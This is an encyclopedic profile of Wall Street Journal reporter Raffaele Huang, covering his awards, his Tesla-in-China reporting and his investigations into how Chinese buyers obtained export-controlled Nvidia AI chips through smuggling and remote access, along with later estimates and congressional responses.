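# Raffaele Huang, Wall Street Journal reporter on Chinese technology

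## Huang's post, beat and awards

Raffaele Huang is a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal* in Singapore, where he covers Asia's technology companies. His prize-winning stories are about China's efforts to do without American technology and the ways Chinese companies get American AI chips that US law denies them.

The fullest public account of Huang's career is two sentences from the National Press Foundation, a non-profit in Washington that trains journalists and awards prizes. It says he is based in Singapore and covers Asia's technology companies, and that he previously worked in Beijing, mainly on corporate news about the car and technology industries. Although he now covers Asia as a whole, the work that won him prizes was about China.

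The note is undated. The Foundation lists a prize under Huang's name that it announced in January 2025, so the current page is no older than that. The public notices about Huang do not give the year he joined the *Journal*, when he moved to Singapore, any earlier employer or his training.

Other reporters' notes on the same site are fuller. The National Press Foundation's note on Stu Woo, a colleague who shared the prize, lists a degree from Brown University, a start at the *Journal* as an intern in San Francisco in 2008, a move to the sports section in New York in 2012 and work as a foreign correspondent since 2016. The third winner, Liza Lin, reported from Shanghai before Singapore, and her note lists earlier prizes and a book. The site therefore doesn't require short notes, and the brevity of Huang's probably reflects only what he or the newspaper sent in. His note is good evidence of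 his post and beat, but it doesn't show when or why he changed either.

### The Journal in Singapore

On 2 May 2024, the *Journal*'s editor-in-chief, Emma Tucker, told staff by letter that the paper was moving its Asian headquarters from Hong Kong to Singapore, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Her stated reason was that many of the companies the paper covers had already made the same move. Earlier that year, Hong Kong had brought in a new national security law, which critics said was scaring foreign businesses away.

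The letter announced a reorganisation as well as the move. Tucker combined business, finance and economics coverage in one group, whose editor would be based in Singapore, and planned to fill other posts in both cities. The paper also laid off eight reporters from its Hong Kong and Singapore offices, according to the staff union.

There is no evidence that Huang's own move was part of the reorganisation, which mostly affected Hong Kong. He came from Beijing, where the *Journal* still had a bureau. The *Taipei Times* does not mention him, and he may have moved before or after the letter.

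### AI chips and the export controls

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model is mostly this kind of arithmetic, repeated over huge amounts of data, and running the finished model takes more of it. One chip is far too slow for the largest models, so companies link thousands of them together in data centres. Performance then depends heavily on how quickly the chips can pass results to each other, as well as on the speed of each chip. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after AI chips, including the A100, its successor the H100 and the later Blackwell generation.

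Governments care about these chips because a lead in the most powerful ones brings a geopolitical and technological advantage, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks. Since 2022, the US Commerce Department has used export controls to limit China's access to these chips. The controls cover chips that depend on American inputs and technology, so they can apply to an American-designed processor made in Taiwan.

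The first rules, in October 2022, set two thresholds, and a chip had to reach both before the rules applied to it:

- **Processing.** Take the number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip is working on. The result had to be at least 4,800.
- **Communication.** The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

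The A100 reached both thresholds, so selling it to China now required a US licence. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for the Chinese market. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100, but its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second, below the second threshold, so it was legal to sell. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the communication test, so processing power alone could bring a chip under the rules. Both Chinese versions now required a licence. The department also added a test for smaller chips that were powerful for their area, because buyers could otherwise have reached the same total computing power by buying more of them. And it extended the licence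 requirement to shipments to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

These rules governed the movement of chips across borders. Users in China could get around them by smuggling chips in or by remotely using chips in data centres abroad. The rules did not cover remote access, whereas smuggling broke them and depended on weak enforcement. C4ADS says China has a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips, which it attributes to poor coordination between jurisdictions and gaps in enforcement.

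American policy has since loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The Wire China (2026) described this as a reversal of years of export control policy. On the same day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a US-based network that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Huang wrote the prize-winning stories before the reversal, while the rules were still getting tighter.

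### The awards

Huang's largest prize is the 2024 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade. The National Press Foundation has run the award since 2019 for journalism that improves public understanding of international business and trade. Roush (2025) reported the win on 15 January 2025 in *WSJ wins NPF award for trade reporting*. The award formally went to the Journal for a series by Lin, Huang and Woo, and Lin accepted it at a dinner on 20 February.

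According to the National Press Foundation, the series covered China's "Delete America" campaign to replace US companies' technology with domestic products, how far the Chinese government went to revive the telecoms and electronics company Huawei despite US trade restrictions, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The smuggling story ran in July 2024 as "The Underground Network Sneaking Nvidia Chips Into China", and the markets site investingLive (2024) soon recommended it to traders as "an interesting read".

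The judges were most impressed by Document 79, a 2022 Chinese government directive obtained by the *Journal*, which orders state-owned companies to replace American and other foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. They noted how closely China guards its state secrets. Their praise was for the newspaper, and the Foundation credits the series to the three reporters jointly without saying who worked on which stories. The award is therefore evidence that Huang was part of the team, but not that he helped obtain Document 79.

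The Foundation also disclosed that Lin, one of the winners, had been a fellow on its trade reporting programme in Singapore in 2023, and said that no staff from that programme took part in the judging.

The same three reporters received an honourable mention for technology reporting, in the group for global publications, at the Society of Publishers in Asia's 2025 awards. *The SOPA 2025 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (2025) lists their entry as "How China is Trying to 'Delete' American Technology". The judges called the work detailed and insightful on China's chip industry and Huawei's role in it, and added that media coverage in China is itself "under challenge". Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li of *Nikkei Asia* won the category's top prize for a series on how China's technology industry was fighting back against US restrictions. Going by the title and the judges' comment, the *Journal* entry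 overlapped heavily with the one that won the Hinrich award, so two juries seem to have honoured much the same work.

Huang and Tracy Qu, also of the *Journal*, were finalists for the 2025 Livingston Awards in international reporting, and although they did not win, this recognition is more relevant to Huang's own specialism. Wallace House (2025), the journalism centre at the University of Michigan that runs the awards, restricts them to journalists under 35, and the 2025 round covered work released in 2024. One panel reads every qualifying entry and picks the finalists, and a second panel chooses the winners. Huang and Qu's entry was one of fourteen in the international category.

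The entry, "China's Chip Evasions", consisted of three stories, which Wallace House links to without giving their titles. Its name doesn't include software or Huawei, which took up much of the Hinrich series, and Lin and Woo aren't credited. The entry ties Huang to the chip investigations much more closely than the team prize does. The age limit also indicates that he did this work fairly early in his career, which his biographical note doesn't mention.

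## How the bylines moved from cars to AI and chips

Huang's biographical note gives his two posts in order, Beijing and then Singapore, but without dates, so the dates have to come from his stories. Most of those are open only to the *Journal*'s subscribers, though a few have been republished by other outlets or appear in other organisations' lists of articles.

The earliest story with a firm date is about Covid-19 rather than cars or chips. In *China Covid-19 Cases Hit Record High, Forcing Fresh Control Measures*, published on 24 November 2022, Huang (2022) reported on one of the last surges under China's zero-Covid policy, which the government abandoned two weeks later. The investment research firm TrendMacro links to the story and gives only his name. The story is weak evidence of what he normally covered, since an outbreak that large can draw in reporters from any beat, but it shows that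 he was covering China for the *Journal* by late 2022.

A later story, *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang* ("Jensen Huang's Chinese gamble"; Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), investigated Nvidia's dealings with China. The Italian weekly *Internazionale* published this translation of a *Journal* story on 19 November 2026 and shortened the four names on it to "Emont, S. Woo, P. Kowsmann, R. Huang". "R. Huang" is almost certainly Raffaele, because he covers this subject and "S. Woo" is probably Stu Woo, who shared the Hinrich award with him.

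The chip investigations and one long article about Tesla fall between the two. *Elon Musk Is Running Out of Road in China* (Huang, Wei and Kubota, 2025) described the carmaker's decline in its second-largest market.

| Date | Story | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2022 | Huang on record Covid cases in China | Public health |
| July 2024 | "The Underground Network Sneaking Nvidia Chips Into China" | AI chips |
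| March and June 2025 | Two stories on China's access to Nvidia chips | AI chips |
| 6 July 2025 | Huang and colleagues on Tesla in China | Cars |
| 19 November 2026 (translation) | Emont and colleagues on Nvidia's business with China | AI chips |

The three Livingston finalist stories also date from 2024, but Wallace House gives no exact dates for them. The open versions of the Covid, Tesla and November 2026 stories have no dateline, so they don't help show when he moved to Singapore. None of these is a car story from the Beijing years. The National Press Foundation's short note is the only evidence for that period.

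These few stories are a poor guide to how much he wrote, since they are easy to find only because others chose to circulate them. Dow Jones, the *Journal*'s parent company, sent the Tesla article out on its newswire and a brokerage site reposted it, while *Internazionale* translated the Nvidia investigation. Outlets republish long features and scoops far more often than short items on company results, so a count of copies would over-represent his prominent stories. Because his best-known work is about chips, such a count probably makes his turn away from cars look sharper than it was.

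The surname can also cause misattribution, because some of the routine reports on Chinese car sales on the same brokerage site are by another Dow Jones reporter named Huang. A careless search could easily credit Raffaele with *Chinese Automakers' Sales Largely Fail to Gallop Into New Year*, which Jiahui Huang (2026) wrote in March 2026.

### Tesla in China

The Tesla article is the best example of Huang's company reporting that non-subscribers can read. Huang is the first of three reporters in the byline, and a fourth, Grace Zhu, contributed. They argue that Beijing courted Tesla to strengthen China's own electric car industry, that the plan worked, and that Tesla is now losing to the rivals it helped create.

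In 2018 Tesla announced a factory in Shanghai, becoming the first foreign carmaker Beijing allowed to build cars in China without a local partner. The government also gave it cheap land, low-interest loans and tax incentives. Officials compared this to putting a predatory catfish into a pond of sluggish fish, because local carmakers would have to speed up or be eaten. Tesla's arrival got Chinese buyers interested in electric cars and helped build a supply chain that its competitors could use too. Some of them adopted its methods, such as casting a car's frame in aluminium under high pressure, which replaces hundreds of manufacturing steps with one.

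In May 2025 Tesla sold slightly fewer than 40,000 cars in China, 30% fewer than a year earlier. Over the same year the market for new-energy vehicles, which are fully electric cars and plug-in hybrids, grew by 28%. Tesla's share of that market had fallen to 4%, from 11% in early 2021, according to data from the China Passenger Car Association. The Chinese company BYD had about 29%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had about 3% after selling electric cars for only about a year.

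Tesla could have lost share since 2021 without selling fewer cars, because the whole market had grown so much. The 30% drop is better evidence of decline, although it compares only two months. Together, the two growth rates imply that Tesla's share was still about 7% in May 2024, so nearly half of the fall in share since 2021 came in the last year.

The cars themselves are part of the explanation. Tesla's bestseller in China, the Model Y, started at about $36,700, while BYD's competing Sealion 07 started at about $26,400. Chinese rivals offered refrigerators, selfie cameras and several large screens. According to people familiar with the matter, Tesla's China team told headquarters in early 2021 that local buyers wanted more entertainment apps and a seamless connection to their phones. American managers replied that these weren't a priority. The team raised the issue again in 2023 and 2024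 and felt dismissed. Tesla began adding some popular Chinese apps in 2023, but fewer than its rivals had.

Self-driving was a harder problem because both the Chinese and US governments restricted what Tesla needed. Tesla trains its Full Self-Driving software, which still needs an attentive driver, on millions of video clips of real journeys, mostly American ones. In April 2024 Musk flew to Beijing and won tentative approval from the premier, Li Qiang, to launch it in China. China requires carmakers to train such systems on local driving data but restricts sending that data abroad, and Tesla did its training in the United States. Tesla offered to redact sensitive parts of the video, but the volume it wanted to transfer still worried officials. The alternative was to train the software inside China, but US export controls kept out the advanced chips Tesla needed to do so. After nearly nine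 months, the talks reached an impasse.

Tesla then tried to get around the regulators. In February 2025 it used an ambiguity in the rules to begin sending some of the features to Chinese cars as software updates, and officials responded by requiring approval for every driver-assistance update. A free one-month trial in March also ended with regulators objecting that Tesla was treating drivers as guinea pigs.

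Musk's standing in Beijing had also changed. In January 2025 China's vice-president, Han Zheng, told Musk that Beijing hoped he would play a "constructive role" in relations with Washington. People who consult with Chinese officials told the *Journal* that Musk wasn't receptive, and that after his break with President Trump, Beijing no longer saw him as a geopolitical asset. But when trade tensions rose in 2025, Li made clear that retaliation against the United States should not affect Tesla's Chinese operation.

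The market figures come from an industry association, and several sources are named, including a former Tesla owner who had switched to Xiaomi and two car industry consultants. One consultant, former General Motors executive Michael Dunne, said that Musk was "probably closer to sunset than sun up" in China. But the details about headquarters, the data talks and Beijing's opinion of Musk come from unnamed people, which makes them harder to check. Some of the unnamed Tesla employees were under pressure to meet rising sales targets, which gave them a reason to blame the product. Tesla didn't respond to the reporters, who instead cited its April statement that competition would speed up the adoption of electric cars and help its sales in the long term.

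Huang and colleagues don't establish how much of Tesla's decline is due to better competitors and how much to government favour. Apple was China's leading phone maker in 2023 but had dropped to third by the time of the article, after rivals offered popular features at lower prices and Beijing restricted officials' use of Apple devices and subsidised domestic brands. Tesla faced a similar mixture. The former owner who had switched to Xiaomi liked its voice assistant, but he had also worked for a state-owned company that told him not to park his Tesla in its compound.

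### Nvidia in November 2026

Sixteen months after the Tesla article, Huang shared the byline on another story about an American company's dependence on China, this time Nvidia. The obstacle was now mostly in Washington rather than in Beijing, as it had been for Tesla. Emont and colleagues argue that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a business worth tens of billions of dollars on Chinese demand through a network of Asian partners, and lobbied Washington to leave that route open. Chinese developers either smuggled the chips in or used them remotely in countries such as Malaysia.

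Nvidia earned $12.4 billion in revenue in China between January and July 2026, or 7% of its worldwide total. That figure leaves out Chinese demand that reaches Nvidia through other countries. Culper Research, a short seller, estimated the true share at more than 20% for the last financial year. Culper profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its estimate warrants more caution than the company's accounts, but other analysts also attributed many billions more to Chinese customers.

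The *Journal*'s reporters used shipping records as well as interviews. According to the records, Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's Asian partners, arranged to send almost $12 billion worth of high-end Nvidia processors to Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. The records cover orders for hundreds of thousands of chips, but not how many arrived or where they came from. Megaspeed says its business is legal and complies with US export controls, and Nvidia says it does all it can to prevent smuggling.

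The reporters also wrote that on 16 November Washington announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips in third countries' data centres, which earlier rules had not prohibited.

### Why he turned to chips

His new post and the export controls could each explain the turn. It began before January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek drew attention to Chinese AI with a low-cost model that "stunned the world", in the words of The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The story on Nvidia smuggling had come out six months earlier, and the three Livingston stories were all from 2024. DeepSeek may well have increased interest in the stories that followed. It had relied on Nvidia's chips, so its success made it more important to know how many of those chips Chinese developers had. That question was still open in April 2026, when DeepSeek previewed V4, a new model adapted for Huawei's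 chips, without disclosing which processors it had used for training.

The export controls fit the dates much better. The first rules came in October 2022 and tighter ones a year later, and Huang was publishing on chip smuggling by July 2024. The controls also created that subject, because Chinese companies could previously buy Nvidia's best processors legally and had no need of smugglers. Emont and colleagues add a second cause, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days after Huang's Covid story. The launch sent Chinese companies racing to catch up in AI just as the United States began to cut off their supply of the chips.

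This explains why the *Journal* wanted such stories, but not why Huang wrote them. The obvious reason is his post in Singapore, where his beat is technology companies and no longer includes cars by name. But it is unclear when he moved there. If he moved before the summer of 2024, the new beat may have led him to chips. If he moved later, his work on chips may have helped him get the beat.

The change may also have been smaller than the titles suggest. Huang already covered technology companies in Beijing, and he was still writing about carmakers in July 2025. By then the two subjects overlapped, as Tesla's failed attempt to train its software in China shows. A reporter who followed carmakers into self-driving would eventually have encountered the export controls. Most likely, the controls turned part of his existing beat into a major story, and the Singapore post gave him more room to pursue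 it. This is an inference, and he has given no public explanation that would confirm it.

### In his own voice

Huang has spoken on at least one *Journal* podcast, in 2025, about TikTok's algorithm and Beijing's approval. The algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, was a sticking point in the sale of TikTok's American business because China restricts the export of such technology. The episode's exact date is unconfirmed. Its transcript was generated automatically and misspells his first name as "Raphael", so it isn't reliable enough to quote.

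He is not known to have given a personal view on the risks of AI, or on whether the United States should sell chips to China, in any interview, essay or talk. His articles don't establish his views either. The November 2026 story is blunt about the loopholes that let Chinese companies obtain Nvidia's chips, but four reporters share the byline, and a translator chose the wording of the Italian version.

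## The investigations into China's access to Nvidia chips

Huang's best-documented chip investigations are three *Journal* stories from 2024 and 2025. The first two are about smuggling, and the third is about remote access to chips abroad.

### July 2024: the underground market

In *The Underground Network Sneaking Nvidia Chips Into China* (July 2024), the *Journal* investigated whether Chinese buyers could still get the A100 and H100, and how easily. Huang shares credit for the story with Lin and Woo.

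The *Journal* found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. Many of those said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. Most took preorders and promised delivery within weeks, and some sold complete eight-chip servers for about $300,000. At the small end of the trade, a 26-year-old student carried six chips into China on the way home for a holiday, for a fee of $100 each.

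Advertisements are weak evidence, and the *Journal* conceded that some sellers might not have the chips they advertised, or might be offering refurbished older ones. It said outright counterfeits would be nearly impossible, since nothing else looks or performs like Nvidia's best processors. That doesn't rule out sellers who had no chips, so the checks on actual purchases matter more. The *Journal* confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and examined transaction records, customs filings and photographs of the chips. The filings showed that one merchant in Shenzhen had received 60 Nvidia processors in March 2024, although the *Journal* had only the merchant's word that they were A100s.

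The strongest evidence in the story comes from official procurement documents, which showed Chinese universities and research institutes, mainly Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, buying small quantities of advanced Nvidia chips after the US tightened its rules in late 2023. Any A100s they bought might have been stock from before the controls, but any H100s delivered under these contracts had come through unofficial channels, because the first controls took effect before the H100 went on sale and Nvidia never officially shipped it to China.

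Resellers typically asked $22,500 for an A100 and $32,400 for an H100, markups of 125% and roughly 30% over the usual costs of about $10,000 and $25,000. The sellers said prices had more than halved since the previous summer, which implies that an A100 had then cost over $45,000 and an H100 over $64,800. They attributed the fall to steadier supply and less panic buying. Washington had tightened the controls in the meantime, so if the sellers were right, the new rules had not made the chips scarcer in this market. The student earned $600 for six chips that would have sold for at least $135,000 at these prices.

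The *Journal* couldn't establish the size of the market but believed it was relatively small. It cited a median estimate of 12,500 AI chips smuggled a year from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It also cited the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Nvidia sold more than 2.6 million A100s, H100s and scaled-down versions of them worldwide in 2023. The first figure is about 0.5% of the second.

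That ratio is only a rough guide. Its numerator is the midpoint of a very uncertain estimate of a hidden trade, and the denominator, another firm's estimate for particular models, includes chips that Nvidia sold to China legally. A share of world sales is also a poor measure of what the smuggled chips were worth to China, where legal supply was short. As a rough check based on the sellers' claims, 25 sellers with two dozen chips a month each would sell 7,200 a year, and 70 would sell about 20,000. The CNAS figure falls between these totals, but not every seller claimed that much, and several may have been offering the same stock.

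Nvidia told the *Journal* that it complied with the controls, didn't sell restricted chips to China and expected its partners to apply the same standard to every transaction. The market could exist even if all of this is true, because Nvidia sells its data-centre chips to manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which build them into servers. Neither Nvidia nor the manufacturer can easily see where a customer then sends a server. Both manufacturers said that they also followed the rules. On 9 July, Nvidia said it was investigating reports that unauthorised parties claimed to have "small numbers of restricted products for sale", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Probes Reports of Chip Control Evasion* (2024).

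None of the people involved, including the student, the sellers and the Singapore broker who supplied the student's chips, appears under a full name, so readers can't check them. But independent support soon followed. C4ADS worked with the *New York Times* on an article published that August and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities that had bought restricted Nvidia chips.

### March 2025: orders for Blackwell chips

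In early 2025, it was unclear whether the same trade could supply Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia's newest AI chips, defying U.S. curbs* (March 2025), Huang and Lin found that traders in China were already selling Blackwell servers, some promising delivery in six weeks.

Their best evidence is a single transaction. James Luo, a vendor in Shenzhen, said that a customer in Shanghai had ordered more than a dozen Blackwell servers in January. The *Journal* saw the contract and records showing that the customer had put about $3 million into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the deal is complete. This is better evidence than an advertisement because the seller is named and a buyer had committed money. But Luo planned to ship the servers by mid-March, after the story came out, so the records show an order and a deposit but not a delivery.

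Huang and Lin also cautioned that even if Chinese buyers got the chips, there might not be enough of them to build a world-leading AI system. Luo's order, for example, was for little more than 100 chips if each server held eight, like those in the July 2024 story. The largest AI models need thousands.

Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still rejected the idea that AI chips were being diverted to China. Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, reported his denial on 17 May. Jensen Huang argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could put one in a pocket or backpack, and that Nvidia's customers policed themselves carefully. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* countered that criminals smuggle stolen cars across borders, so a server's weight offers little protection.

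### June 2025: training in Malaysia

People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder in early 2025, partly because of American pressure. Their next story, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (June 2025), described what some Chinese developers did instead. It reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model.

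The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Its staff had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program because they knew major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, about a hundredth of what they had brought. The results included the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the finished model's output.

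The company was renting about 2,400 chips, at eight per server. One of the July 2024 sellers would have needed more than eight years to deliver that many at its rate of two dozen a month.

No restricted chip entered China in this case, so it was not smuggling. Huang and Lin wrote that it was "opaque" whether anyone was breaking US rules or guidance, because several intermediaries usually stand between the Chinese user and Nvidia. In its last days, the Biden administration had proposed limits on how many chips each country could buy, with conditions that could have barred Chinese companies from using the chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap the limits, but also warned American companies to take steps to stop customers from training Chinese AI models on US chips. Thea Kendler, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the reporters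 that officials had been "consistently concerned" about remote access.

Later sources support their caution about the law. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, a chip-smuggling estimate from a research group that studies trends in AI, described such use as generally permitted, subject to sanctions checks and limits on what the chips are used for. That month, the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* recommended a new law letting the Commerce Department restrict cloud access in the same way as exports. The new restrictions on chips in third countries came only in November 2026.

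The engineers' company is unnamed, and much of the account comes from people involved in the project. The wider evidence is easier to check. Adam Ooi, an investor, had put $5 million into a fund that leased AI servers to customers in China and elsewhere. Taiwanese trade figures showed that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. The figures don't show how many of those chips Chinese companies used, because the region's data centres also have Western customers.

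This time Nvidia defended selling abroad. A representative said it was good for American security if the world's cloud services ran on American infrastructure rather than foreign competitors'. Malaysia's trade ministry didn't answer the reporters before publication but responded within a week. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that AI servers weren't controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres there could make their own commercial decisions, although circumventing export controls was illegal.

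### How the findings have held up

American prosecutors have since alleged smuggling on a far larger scale than the first two stories described. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, one of the two manufacturers that had assured the *Journal* in 2024 of their compliance. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that prosecutors accuse Liaw of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. According to Epoch AI, the scheme included the B200, a Blackwell chip, from April 2025. If the allegations are true, Blackwell chips were reaching China in large numbers within weeks of Huang and Lin's March 2025 story.

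Smaller cases look more like the market of July 2024. Prosecutors in Florida told a court that one group had shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, or roughly 100 a month. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts by the group, involving H100s and H200s.

In September 2026, C4ADS provided evidence independent of sellers and prosecutors. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers were of the same kind as in the July 2024 story, and the records were similar. The average price was about $30,000, close to what resellers had asked for an H100, though the models may differ. C4ADS also traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It says these totals are almost certainly too low because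 it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). It was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, its former partner in Singapore, in June 2025, but Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

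In his testimony, he conceded the central claim of the first two stories, that restricted chips were getting through. The testimony doesn't confirm any particular seller's account or bear on whether the Malaysian project was legal. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also listed smuggling and "remote access workarounds" as separate concerns in his opening statement, published in Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

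### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

The smuggling market now appears larger than the *Journal* suggested. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the estimate excludes remote access.

Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method adds up alleged diversions from the legitimate supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other estimates resale inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells.

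The July 2024 story matters mostly for the second method. Epoch AI lists the story's 70 distributors and 25 direct contacts as evidence of resale, but does not assign them a number of chips because it found the story "vague about total volumes". The student with six chips and the Shenzhen merchant with 60 match two cases in Epoch AI's tables. Together, those cases account for about 21 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the table of diversions.

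For 2024, Epoch AI follows a later CNAS study and assumes, with 90% confidence, that there were between 38 and 150 sellers. It uses a lognormal distribution with a median of about 75 (the square root of 38 × 150), close to the *Journal*'s count, although the *New York Times* had found nearly 100 sellers. The range for each seller's volume is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, or 17 to 1,000 a month, and the "dozens" that sellers described to the *Journal* are near the bottom of it. The *Journal*'s story therefore supports the assumed number of sellers, but the high total depends on bigger dealers that other newspapers found, such as a vendor who told the *New York Times* about a single order for 2,000 chips.

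The estimate depends heavily on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which make up almost nine-tenths of the diversions in the table and were both unproven when Epoch AI published it. It also depends on the share of smuggling that becomes known, which is largely a guess, with a range of 10% to 80%.

Even so, the estimate of 12,500 smuggled chips a year now looks far too low. In its later study, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Using 140,000 in the *Journal*'s comparison would raise the ratio from 0.5% to about 5%, though this would compare smuggling in 2024 with sales in 2023. Some of the difference is probably real growth in smuggling, which CNAS had expected.

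Huang and Lin's caveat about Blackwell is also weaker now. Epoch AI's median estimate is comparable to the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time, although the Chinese computing power was shared among many buyers. A U.S. official has said that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga.

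### How Congress used the reporting

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, cited the July 2024 story within a week of its publication. His 8 July letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, repeated the story's phrase "barely concealed network" and its figure of 70 distributors (Office of Sen. John Kennedy, 2024). It also kept the *Journal*'s qualification that the sellers only "purport" to have restricted chips.

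Later that month, Kennedy raised the matter at a Senate Banking Committee hearing with Kendler, who was still in office. His source was the *Journal*'s investigation, according to HYGO News' *Kennedy on Advanced AI chips sold to China*. Kendler said the department could put companies in an evasion network on its trade blacklist, and Kennedy replied, "But you haven't done it yet", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is ‘Disturbing,’ Senator Says* (2024). Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, shared the concern but thought it showed the department's export control bureau needed more money.

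Marco Rubio, then a senator, went beyond the *Journal*'s evidence in a September 2024 letter, *Rubio Letter to Secretary Raimondo re. Semiconductor Export Control Loopholes* (Rubio, 2024). He told Raimondo that the *Journal* had exposed 70 Chinese entities that import thousands of chips a year and distribute them to buyers linked to the Chinese army. The sellers' claims could plausibly add up to thousands a year, but the *Journal* had not verified this for all 70, and its story didn't report sales to army-linked buyers. Rubio wanted her department to refuse licences for advanced chips to any company based in China.

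These documents partly support the National Press Foundation's statement that Senate and House committees, and individual lawmakers calling for tighter controls, had cited the prize-winning series. Kennedy's questions support the part about Senate committees, and the two letters support the part about individual lawmakers. No House committee document from before the award is known to cite the chip story. The Foundation was describing the whole series, so a House committee may have cited the articles on Document 79 or Huawei instead.

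Two letters to the Commerce Department in March 2026 cited a *Journal* article on the Supermicro arrests by Huang and Katherine Hamilton. Cotton and Huizenga used it to argue for technology that verifies where chips are. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren named both reporters in a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026) that asked the department to pause export licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

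Banks and Warren also cited the story of the hard drives, but got its date wrong. They argued that reporting "available at the time" contradicted Jensen Huang's May 2025 denial, and gave the engineers' trip to Malaysia as an example. Raffaele Huang and Lin published that story on 12 June, almost four weeks after the denial, and it was about remote access rather than diverted chips. Their March story on Blackwell orders would have supported the senators' argument better, since it was about smuggling and came out two months before the denial.
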